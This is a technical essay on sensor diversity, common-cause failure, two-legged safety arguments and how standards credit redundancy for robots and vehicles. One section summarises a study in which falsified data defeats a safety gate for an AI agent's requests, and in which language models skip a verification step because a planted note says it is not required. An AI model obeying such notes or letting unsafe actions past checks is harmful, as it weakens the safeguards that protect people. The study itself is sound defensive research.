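A camera and an ultrasonic sensor that draw power from the same voltage converter are diverse but not independent in operation, because a failed converter disables both. If the converter also powers the safety relay's coil, its failure cuts the motor power and the robot stops. If the coil has its own supply and the software treats missing sensor data as a clear aisle, the robot keeps driving with no detection.

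Diversity can sometimes make up for a shared dependence, such as a common cooling system. The A320 had two types of flight control computer, with different manufacturers and processors. On one flight the air conditioning failed, and both computers of one type stopped working because they contained a batch of components that did not meet the required temperature range. The other type took over, although the failure had also affected its cooling. Another pair of the first type, with components from the same batch, would probably have failed too.

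### When the checker uses the same evidence

A planner and its checker can differ in every technical respect and still use the same wrong information. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this effect on a simulated electricity network. Twenty-six solar installations feed power into local lines, whose voltage must stay within 5% of its nominal value. An AI agent, or any other software, requests permission for some installations to export more. A gate then calculates the resulting voltages from the laws of physics and approves or rejects the request.

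The gate contains no learned parts, but it uses the same estimate of the network's current state as the agent. That estimate relies heavily on readings that the solar installations send through cloud services. Xia let an attacker alter these readings just enough to hide a coming violation. The largest change to any reported voltage was typically about 0.5%, and the standard tests for bad data seldom detected the changes.

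Xia generated 1,654 requests and used a separate model of the true network, hidden from the gates, to determine which requests were unsafe. Without an attack, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests in the attacked group.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate, with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
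| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Also asks the solar installations for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Also tests whether four customers' meters agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Also adds the predicted rise to those meter readings and checks the limit | 3% | 21% |

The meters work because the attacker does not control them. Xia's full design also carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction, which brings the two rates to 3.1% and 22%. Safe requests would be rejected less often in ordinary use, because all those in the experiment were within 1% of the limit.

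Xia also fed the four meter readings into the estimate of the network's state, instead of checking the limit against them directly. With both gates set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the gate using the improved estimate let through 32% of the unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. The many false readings outweighed the four meter readings, which moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back to the truth. Giving all the solar readings much less weight nearly closed the gap, but that requires engineers to decide in advance which source to distrust.

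Robot designers face this choice whenever software fuses several sensors into one estimate. Suppose a camera-based tracker puts the nearest person at 3 metres, the scanner measures 1 metre, and the fusion program weights them equally. The average is 2 metres, so the robot, which brakes at 1.2 metres, continues at full speed. If the scanner can stop the robot by itself, the robot brakes despite the tracker's mistake. Fusion may still give the better estimate when neither sensor is badly wrong. Xia similarly found that the estimate did better than the direct check when the attacker controlled only a few installations.

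Even the independent gate had a hidden dependence on the solar installations' reported output, which it used to calculate the predicted rise. An attacker who knew this could make the rise look smaller, and attacks designed for this weakness got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then based the prediction on the limits that the operator had set. The best remaining attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimate with the meter readings added.

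The independent gate also did not fully protect against ordinary errors in the records. When the records showed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three phases (its separate live conductors), the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate 12%. The independent gate still made errors because it used the same records to interpret the meters. For these errors, querying the solar installations again was nearly as informative as reading the meters, because nobody had falsified the installations' readings. Xia writes that a source's independence depends on the threat being considered.

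Xia also gave three language models access to the meters and let them decide whether to check. They usually did, and none approved an unsafe request in full under the attack. When the data included a note that verification was not required, two of the three models approved at least one such request. The results come from one simulated power network in a steady state, so the percentages do not carry over to robots, but the way the gate fails is not specific to electricity.

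### Two lines of evidence for one source

Adding a radar gives the robot a second channel that can stop it, which protects people when the first fails. Engineers can also add a second line of evidence about an existing channel, for example by testing a stop program they have already proved correct. This changes nothing on the robot, but protects the assessor from accepting a false claim about the channel.

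Bloomfield and Littlewood call such a case a two-legged argument. The safety case for the reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used one, and a British defence standard recommended combining a logical proof with statistical tests. The proof shows that a program meets its specification in every case, but the specification may be wrong. The tests can reveal a wrong specification, but they cover only some cases, which may not resemble real use.

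Suppose the claim is that a stop function fails less than once in 1,000 times that it is needed. If the tests are representative, 4,603 demands without a failure give 99% confidence. The assessor's doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false, then depends on three quantities. Let a be the doubt that remains if the tests are representative, p the probability that they are not, and q the probability that the specification is wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume, pessimistically, that a line of evidence is worthless if its assumption is false. The doubt is then at most:

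- a(1 − p) + p with tests alone
- q with the proof alone
- q × [a(1 − p) + p] with both, if the two assumptions fail independently

With all three quantities at 0.1, confidence is 81% with tests alone, 90% with the proof alone and 98.1% with both. But if the tests are unrepresentative exactly when the specification is wrong, confidence with both is only 90%, the same as with the proof alone. If the two assumptions fail together half as often, confidence is 94.5%. Some dependence is likely, since an engineer who misunderstands how people use the warehouse may get both the specification and the test scenarios wrong.

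A failed test also affects both lines of argument. A single failure disproves the claim that the program has no faults, so the tests alone must support the reliability claim. They can still do so with the same 99% confidence, but only if the program also handles 6,635 demands successfully.

Doubt about a claimed failure rate can matter more than the rate itself. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show that someone who believes with probability 1 − x that a system's chance of failure is below y can conclude only that the chance is below x + y − xy. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the system always fails if the claim is false. With 98.1% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure could be as high as 1 in 50. The assumption is extreme, but it shows why 98.1% confidence is far from enough to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

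### When a second line of evidence adds little or lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed probability model of the same combination. It represents an assessor's beliefs about the specification and about the test oracle, which decides whether each test result counts as a pass. In the model, any program passes both a proof against a wrong specification and tests judged by a wrong oracle. They calculated how much confidence the assessor should have after a successful proof and thousands of tests without failure, and got very different answers for three sets of beliefs.

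| Assessor's beliefs beforehand | Tests alone | Proof alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably still right | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too | 70.76% | 67.018% | 67.025% |
| The specification is almost certainly right, but few programs are perfect | 99.96% | 96.6% | 96.7% |

With the beliefs in the top row, each line of evidence compensates for weaknesses in the other. The assessor puts the chance of a wrong specification at 35%, but in five out of seven such cases the oracle is right and the tests would expose the error. Doubt falls from 12% to 4.5%.

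With the values in the middle row, 19,921 successful tests raise the confidence from the proof by less than 0.01 percentage points. The proof already covers nearly all the cases in which the specification is right. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost always wrong too, so the tests would pass whatever the program did.

In the bottom row, a successful proof lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. This assessor is 99.97% sure of the specification but thinks only about one program in 100 is perfect. A flawed program almost never passes a proof against a correct specification, but any program passes against a wrong one. The successful proof is therefore surprising, and it raises the assessor's estimate that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to about 3.7%, which also undermines the reason for trusting the program.

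Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and leave open whether real assessors would ever hold similar ones. The example still shows a difference between adding evidence and adding a second channel. In a system that fails only if both channels fail, adding a channel cannot make a failure to stop more likely. Favorable evidence, however, can weaken an argument, because it also changes beliefs about the assumptions behind other evidence.

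The middle row is the more practical warning because it describes an easy mistake. Suppose engineers prove that the robot's field program commands a stop whenever an obstacle comes within 1.2 metres. They then run thousands of tests, counting a pass whenever the program issues the command at that distance. The test oracle comes from the specification, so the tests pass even though a loaded robot can't stop within 1.2 metres. If a pass instead requires the fully loaded robot to stop before it touches a dummy placed in its path, the first test at full speed reveals the error.

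Some methods of calculating confidence cannot show the benefit of a second line of evidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe their earlier method, which multiplied the confidence in every supporting claim. Under that rule, 90% confidence in tests and 90% in a code analysis give 81%, which is lower than either alone. The rule suits claims that must all be true, but not claims that support one conclusion in different ways, and their new method treats the two cases separately. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds it hard to reach high confidence in an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which every claim has to hold, and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might do better.

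### What diversity costs

A diverse source needs its own parts, software, maintenance and assurance evidence. It also needs a component to combine its output with the other source's, and that component can become a new shared cause of failure. If the scanner and the radar send their stop requests to one arbiter, a crash of the arbiter blocks both requests, unless the robot stops when it loses the arbiter's signal.

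Diverse sources will also disagree, even when both are working. The scanner may measure 1.3 metres to the front of a shelf while the radar measures 1.1 metres to a bolt sticking out of it. The A320 treats a computer as failed only if its control and monitoring channels differ by more than a threshold for a set period. A robot that waited 0.25 seconds before acting on a disagreement would travel half a metre at full speed, so its protective field would have to be that much longer.

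The simplest rule for a wheeled robot is that any source can stop it. Majority voting suits systems that cannot safely stop, but it can lose the benefit of diversity by overruling the one source that detects a hazard because it differs from the others. Suppose a worker leans out from a ladder above the scanner's plane while low sun dazzles the camera, and only the radar detects the worker. The scanner and camera both indicate a clear aisle, so a majority vote sends the robot on.

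Letting any source stop the robot increases false stops. If the scanner stops the robot needlessly once every five hours and the radar once every two hours, an eight-hour shift has about 5.6 false stops, compared with 1.6 from the scanner alone. Similarly, when the number of meters in the electricity study rose from one to 16, Xia's gate approved fewer of the unsafe requests under attack (0.2%, down from 19%) but rejected more of the safe ones (37%, up from 11%). More accurate sensors reduce both kinds of error. Cutting the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered false rejections from 36% to 9% and unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4%.

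Designers can also limit where the extra source has authority. Xia suggests reserving the independent check for requests close to the voltage limit, since it almost never rejects other requests. The warehouse robot's radar might be able to stop the robot only in aisles open to pickers. The system that identifies the robot's aisle would then need safety evidence too, because a robot that had lost its position could ignore the radar among people.

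## How much risk a second source removes

If the warehouse robot's scanner and radar can each stop it, the robot hits a person only when both fail on the same demand. A demand is an occasion when the robot has to stop, such as when a person steps into its path. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together once in a million demands only if their failures are statistically independent, meaning that a scanner failure doesn't make a radar failure more likely.

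### Hard demands and covariance

For any two sources,

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate chances of failure. Cov, the covariance, is the difference between how often they fail together and how often they would do so by coincidence. The equation holds for every pair of sources, so the problem is to find Cov.

Two sources might each fail on 9% of a hard 1% of demands and on one in 10,000 of the rest. Each then fails on 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 of all demands, or about one in 1,000. On any single demand, the failure of one is assumed not to affect the other. If low sun makes the same 1% hard for both, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² of demands, or about 8 in 100,000. If low sun is the hard condition for one and steam for the other, and the two conditions never coincide, the sources fail together on 2 × 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.98 × 0.0001²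 of demands, or about 2 in 10 million.

| Relation between the two sources | Joint failures per million demands | Share of one source's failures that the other removes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies that fail on exactly the same demands | 999 | None |
| Same hard demands | 81 | 92% |
| Independent failures | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| Hard demands that never coincide | 0.19 | 99.98% |

When the same demands are hard for both sources, joint failures are about 80 times as common as they would be if the sources failed independently. The second source still removes most of the risk, but not 99.9% of it.

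*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) summarises the two models behind these cases. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model explains why programs written by separate teams can fail together. Some demands are harder than others for every team, so if one program fails on a random demand, that demand is probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too. When difficulty varies in the same way for both, the covariance equals the variance of the difficulty, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard.

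Littlewood and Miller's model lets difficulty vary differently for each source, for example because the teams use different methods. The covariance can then be negative, as in the last row of the table. Both models average over the programs a team might have written, so they describe what to expect from a development method but do not give the joint failure rate of a particular pair.

Even a weak correlation between failures can make the joint failure rate much higher than the product of the individual rates. With the same hard demands, the correlation coefficient between the failures is only 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the sources always fail together. If both sources fail with probability p and their correlation is ρ, the joint rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). The same correlation matters more when the sources are more reliable. Compared with independent failures,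 a correlation of 0.08 makes joint failures about 9 times as frequent when p is 1 in 100, and about 80 times as frequent when p is 1 in 1,000.

This affects arguments that allow for only a little dependence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that it would take more than a billion hours of driving to show that a car's sensing is safe without further assumptions. It avoids this by assuming that the errors of different sensing systems are approximately independent, so that the chance of both failing together is at most a constant c times the product of their separate chances. In the low-sun example c would have to be 81, and it would have to be larger still if both sources improved but their correlation stayed the same.

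### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic test of independence examined N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a voter picks the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program decided from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult textbooks but not each other, and they received 15 sample inputs for debugging.

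Knight and Leveson then required each program to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each program so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. They ran the accepted programs on a million more random inputs and compared all 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. A statistical test rejected independence with a score of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough.

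In the published counts, averaged over the 351 possible pairs, a program failed on 702 inputs in a million and a pair failed together on 13. If a correct answer from either program were enough, the second one would remove about 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on only 0.36 inputs in a million, so the observed rate was 36 times higher. Some pairs were much worse. One pair, with a program from each university, failed together on 325 inputs, when independent failures would have produced two.

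Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. The programmer with the most real-time software experience also shared several faults with others.

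### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment tested a casual process rather than N-version programming, because it used classroom programmers, a small problem, weak testing and no prescribed development method. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

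Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their strongest point is that the UCLA study counted identical faults and did not test whether programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, still caused failures on the same inputs. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

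According to the reply, a later NASA experiment, whose group included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and found that failures were dependent, as Knight and Leveson had. Combining three programs by vote still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002 in the NASA experiment and from 0.0007 to 0.00004 in Knight and Leveson's.

The critics reasonably objected that programs of a few hundred lines do not represent a large control system. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for their problem, and they accepted that the result might not extend to others. They disputed the claim that a stricter process would have restored independence, because nobody had run a controlled comparison.

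Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even a much larger experiment could not justify assuming independence for the most dependable systems. To show with 95% confidence that two sources fail together less than once in a million demands, engineers need about 3 million demands without a joint failure. They would run the same test on the combined system if they did not assume independence, so the assumption saves testing only if they accept it without that test.

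Language models have revived the question by making extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was the method's main obstacle and that people have begun generating many versions of a program from one specification. Lower cost does not remove the covariance between the versions' failures, and versions from one model may resemble each other more than the programs written by students on opposite coasts did.

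### The beta factor for hardware

Duplication has a better record in hardware than in software because physical parts tend to wear out independently, as noted in the report on the NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Hardware still has shared causes, such as a bad batch of parts, a voltage surge or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers describe them with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that strike both channels together. Suppose the robot has two relays in series, either of which can cut the motor power. Each welds shut at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a technician tests both every 168 hours (T). The chance that both have welded by the end of the week is about

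βλT + ((1 − β)λT)²

With β at 2%, the probability of both relays failing is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ from shared causes and 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ from independent failures, so shared causes account for over 99% of joint failures. One relay alone fails with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the second relay cuts the risk about 50-fold, which is 1/β. Lowering β through separate suppliers, wiring or maintenance increases this ratio, while more reliable relays barely change it because they lower the risk with one relay and with two by nearly the same factor.

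Joint failures of good hardware are too rare to measure on a single design, so engineers usually choose β with a checklist that scores factors such as separation and surge protection. The checklist works because people have long experience with what makes relays and wiring fail together. The resulting β does not account for a gap shared by two detectors' training images or a wrong braking rate in both programs.

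The fraction of the first source's failures in which the second also fails is still useful for comparing pairs. It is about 2% for the average second program in Knight and Leveson's experiment, 8% in the low-sun example, and 100% for identical copies of a deterministic program with the same input.

### Camera and lidar misses

Joint failures of learned perception are easier to measure because individual detectors still miss many objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector, both neural networks, on the same recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found each of 187,544 labelled objects. These results give each detector's miss rate, and multiplying the two rates gives the joint miss rate expected if the detectors failed independently.

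| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Share of lidar misses that the camera also misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 78% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 73% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% | 81% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 33% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 64% |
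| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 94% |

Distance corresponds to difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A distant object returns few laser points and fills few pixels, so both detectors tend to miss it. But their misses are also correlated within each distance band. Within 10 metres, the range that matters most to a slow robot, both detectors miss the same object almost twice as often as they would if their misses were independent.

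The factor of two is much smaller than the factor of 80 in the low-sun example, partly because the miss rates here are so high. If a detector misses half of all objects, it and a second source can't miss together more than twice as often as independence predicts. The correlation within 10 metres is about 0.16. If two sources that each failed once in 1,000 demands had the same correlation, they would fail together about 160 times as often as independence predicts. Nobody has shown that the correlation would stay the same, and rare failures may have different causes from common ones.

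These figures count objects in single images, but a robot gets many chances to see a person as it approaches. A detector also had to locate each object accurately, so a pedestrian reported half a metre out of place could count as missed, although a robot would still have reason to stop. Both effects make the miss rates look worse than those of a working stop function. The data have no separate labels for light and weather at each object, so the study does not establish how much of the correlation comes from rain or glare. Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work.

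Different sensors can still complement each other for some types of object. Only the camera found 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few laser points. When Cao and colleagues used better detectors, fewer objects were missed by both sensors, but pedestrians were still more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera.

### A shared cause in a three-sensor vote

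*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety framework for BMW's first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. In one simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the camera, lidar and radar miss none, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample gives estimated miss rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

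Suppose instead that the sensors miss pedestrians only in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of encounters, and that in rain they miss 10%, 20% and 30% of them. The average miss rates are the same, but the vote now fails in 9.8% of rainy encounters, or about once in 1,000 overall, some 90 times the first estimate. The 1,000 test encounters would include only about ten in rain. In more than a third of such tests, no two sensors would miss the same pedestrian, and the engineers would see nothing wrong.

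Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full method models shared factors explicitly. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections and long stops occur together. Fault trees, the standard diagrams for combining causes of failure, treat the basic causes as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with invented data, in an example where dense traffic degrades one sensor and also blocks the view of another. Modelling this link raises the calculated importance of a blocked view by about 30%.

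Weather is one shared cause of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that independence can also fail when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when wear and weather combine.

### Correlated errors in other learned systems

Changing a network's design and training data helps less than engineers might hope if its input stays the same. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers on standard academic datasets and varied the training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation of about 0.60. At that correlation, two networks that each failed on 1 in 1,000 images would fail together on about 6 in 10,000, so adding the second would remove only about 40% of the first's failures.

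Training the networks to make different errors reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving them different views of the same object, in this case flat projections of three-dimensional digits, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but their errors were still not independent. These were small classification tasks, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

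Evidence from outside robot control points to the same conclusion. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 language models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks of exam-style questions. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for each model's error rate and for how tempting each wrong answer was. On their scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

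The study also measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. If one model's text helps a program compress the other's, the models share patterns. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, while pairs with the least similar patterns scored 0.086, so they still had about half as much excess agreement. When difference was measured by meaning instead, the scores at the two extremes were almost identical, 0.141 and 0.139, so two models that seem to answer differently may still fail in similar ways. These results are relevant to using one language model to check another's instructions to a robot, but they do not give a miss rate for a person detector.

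### A simple partner that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one source is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous fault. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim the code was fault-free, so it had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

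Let p be the chance that the complex source fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple source is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair fails only if the complex source fails and the simple source is imperfect, because a perfect source never fails.
2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect simple source fails whenever the complex one does.
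3. Whether the simple source contains a fault does not depend on the current demand. A failure of the complex source on that demand therefore leaves q unchanged.

The chance that both fail is then at most p × q. Hard demands no longer affect this bound, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect source fails, and the difficulty of a demand has no effect on whether the source is imperfect.

The bound holds for known values of p and q, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. If the complex source fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood a requirement that the simple source shares. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes common to both, and assume that the pair always fails if such a mistake exists. The total is

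C + (1 − C) × p × q

With C = 10⁻⁵, p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both sources until p and q are 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total falls only to about 10⁻⁵. Only reducing shared mistakes, for example by checking the requirements, can then lower the total much further. The value of C is a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common-cause faults.

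Littlewood and Rushby also report a later method that doesn't need C. If assessors are 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. This can't replace an estimate of the risk, because it leaves up to 15% doubt about the bound, and if the bound is wrong, the pair might fail often.

The result holds only if each source can stop the system by itself and the sources share very little machinery. Perfection means meeting the real safety need, so a proof against a wrong specification does not establish perfection. Engineers must also measure p on realistic demands with a reliable way of judging each outcome, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. If the simple source fails even once during assessment, the claim no longer holds, and engineers must replace the whole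 channel because a repair would not restore the claim. Random hardware failures need a separate calculation.

A 2005 Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London shows why each source needs its own authority. Two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer generated correct commands but could not send them. A simpler, separate unit correctly detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed.

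### Pairing a learned source with a verified one

The result favours a simple, verified partner for a learned source because it requires only a failure estimate for the learned source and a claim of perfection for the partner. Engineers can estimate how often a large network fails, though they cannot plausibly claim that it is perfect. They can analyse a short stop program thoroughly enough to support a claim of perfection. Two learned sources would need joint testing to estimate their covariance, and retraining either one could change that covariance. With a verified partner, retraining the network changes p but not q.

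Suppose the warehouse robot's person detector misses 2% of people and assessors put the probability that the stop program is imperfect at 1%. The bound on the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, plus 10⁻⁵ for shared mistakes. On the worst-case assumption, the stop program alone would have a bound of 10⁻², so the detector reduces it about 50-fold. Because the argument relies on the 2% figure, the detector now needs assurance too. With one person an hour on a collision course, the bound on the hourly failure rate is still about 200 times the upper limit of PL d.

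The allowance for shared mistakes alone would exceed that limit tenfold. A reactor rarely needs an emergency shutdown, whereas a robot may have to stop for people every hour, so the same chance of failure per demand causes far more failures over time in a robot. Frequent demands also provide evidence, since thousands of correct stops practically rule out a mistake that defeats both sources every time, though not one that appears only under a full load.

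The larger obstacle is the sensor. A claim of perfection covers the whole channel, including the sensor, and engineers already know that a flat-plane scanner can detect a crouching worker too late. For the task of protecting every person, q is therefore 1 and the scanner does not improve the bound. Engineers can narrow the claim to people who stand upright on a clear floor, but they have to count the other cases separately. Suppose 1% of encounters involve someone crouching or leaning, and the detector misses 10% of them. Those encounters contribute 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, about five times as much as all the upright encounters. Proving more about the stop program would not reduce that figure, but a sensor that covers the space above the scanner's plane would.

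## What standards and law allow designers to claim

Before building a robot, designers can rarely measure how often two sources will fail together, so several safety standards grant a fixed amount of credit to a pair of sources that the designer has shown to be independent. The rules differ between industries, and all of them predate the neural networks that robots now use for perception.

### IEC 61508: one level, once

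IEC 61508 treats random hardware failures and systematic faults separately. Engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures. They address systematic faults by giving each element a systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses how much confidence its development methods justify. An SC 2 element is sufficient for a SIL 2 function with respect to systematic faults.

Part 2 of the standard contains the credit rule, which fits the diversely assured posture. Designers may treat two elements of capability SC N as SC N+1 if a systematic fault in one cannot defeat the safety function unless the other also has a systematic fault, and if a common-cause analysis shows that the two are sufficiently independent. The gain is never more than one level, and designers may use an element in this way only once. A scanner and a radar that are both SC 2 can therefore count as SC 3, but adding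 a third SC 2 sensor does not produce SC 4. Using two copies of one program does not raise the level.

The pair must also meet the hardware limit for the higher level, which for SIL 3 is a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose each channel fails dangerously 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the rate in MiR's manual. If 10% of those failures affect both channels, shared failures occur at 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and the pair qualifies. If 15% do, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the pair stays at SIL 2, whatever its systematic capability.

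The rule doesn't necessarily save money. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026), which describes a tool for assigning safety functions to processor cores, cites an expert estimate that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 may double the development cost. On that estimate, two SIL 2 elements cost as much as one SIL 3 element, even before adding the cost of the common-cause analysis.

If software for different SILs runs together, IEC 61508 requires all of it to meet the highest of those levels, unless developers show that the parts are independent. A learned detector on the same core as a SIL 2 stop program would therefore need SIL 2 development, which is not feasible for most trained networks. The designer can move the detector to another computer or buy a processor with certified partitioning, which keeps programs on one core from interfering with each other.

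In *SafeDSE*, a checker that runs on a separate core from the program it checks guards against hardware failures in that program's core, while a checker on the same core guards only against systematic faults. Neither arrangement helps if the checker and the program contain the same design mistake. The tool also writes a safety argument for each design. Its checks supported 49% to 62% of the lowest-level claims, and the rest needed evidence that no arrangement of cores can provide.

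ISO 13849 has a similar rule. Under the 2015 edition of its first part, a two-channel system can reach PL e with the software measures for PL c or d if the channels differ in specification, design and coding. Different specifications matter because separately written requirements might have exposed the wrong braking rate that defeated both the scanner and the radar.

### ISO 26262: splitting a requirement

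The car standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Below ASIL A is QM, which stands for ordinary quality management. Part 9 lets designers split one requirement between two independent elements, each with a lower grade. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the two grades always add up to the original:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
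|---|---|
| ASIL D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| ASIL C | C and QM, or B and A |
| ASIL B | B and QM, or A and A |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

When a safety requirement is split between elements, each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Splitting does not change the hardware target, which for ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If two ASIL B elements each fail 10⁻⁷ times per hour and 10% of those failures are shared, the shared failures alone reach that limit.

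The split into D and QM is the most useful one for learned parts. When one element performs the normal function and the other is its safety mechanism, the standard recommends giving the mechanism the higher grade. A manufacturer could then develop a large driving network under ordinary quality management and apply the full ASIL D requirement to a simple monitor that brakes for obstacles. The network would be close to an unassured supplement to an independently assured monitor.

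A QM element differs slightly from an unassured supplement because it still carries a safety requirement, while the supplement carries none. In practice the difference is small, since the monitor has to ensure safety on its own in either case. A monitor that only checked the network's memory for errors would not qualify, because it could not stop the car for an obstacle that the network had missed without any memory error.

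### Aviation: lower levels for independent members

ARP4754A, the guideline that aircraft makers follow when they develop systems, sets development assurance levels from A to E according to how much harm a development error could cause. Level A applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. If a catastrophe would take errors in at least two independent members, such as two flight control computers, the designer can develop either one member to level A or two to level B, with all others no lower than C. Adding a third member does not allow lower levels for the first two.

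The guideline distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members work from different requirements, so one wrong requirement is unlikely to cause errors in both. Item development independence means that different people build the members by different means. Without functional independence, the programs may drop to lower assurance levels, but the work on their shared requirements stays at level A. These rules also fit the diversely assured posture.

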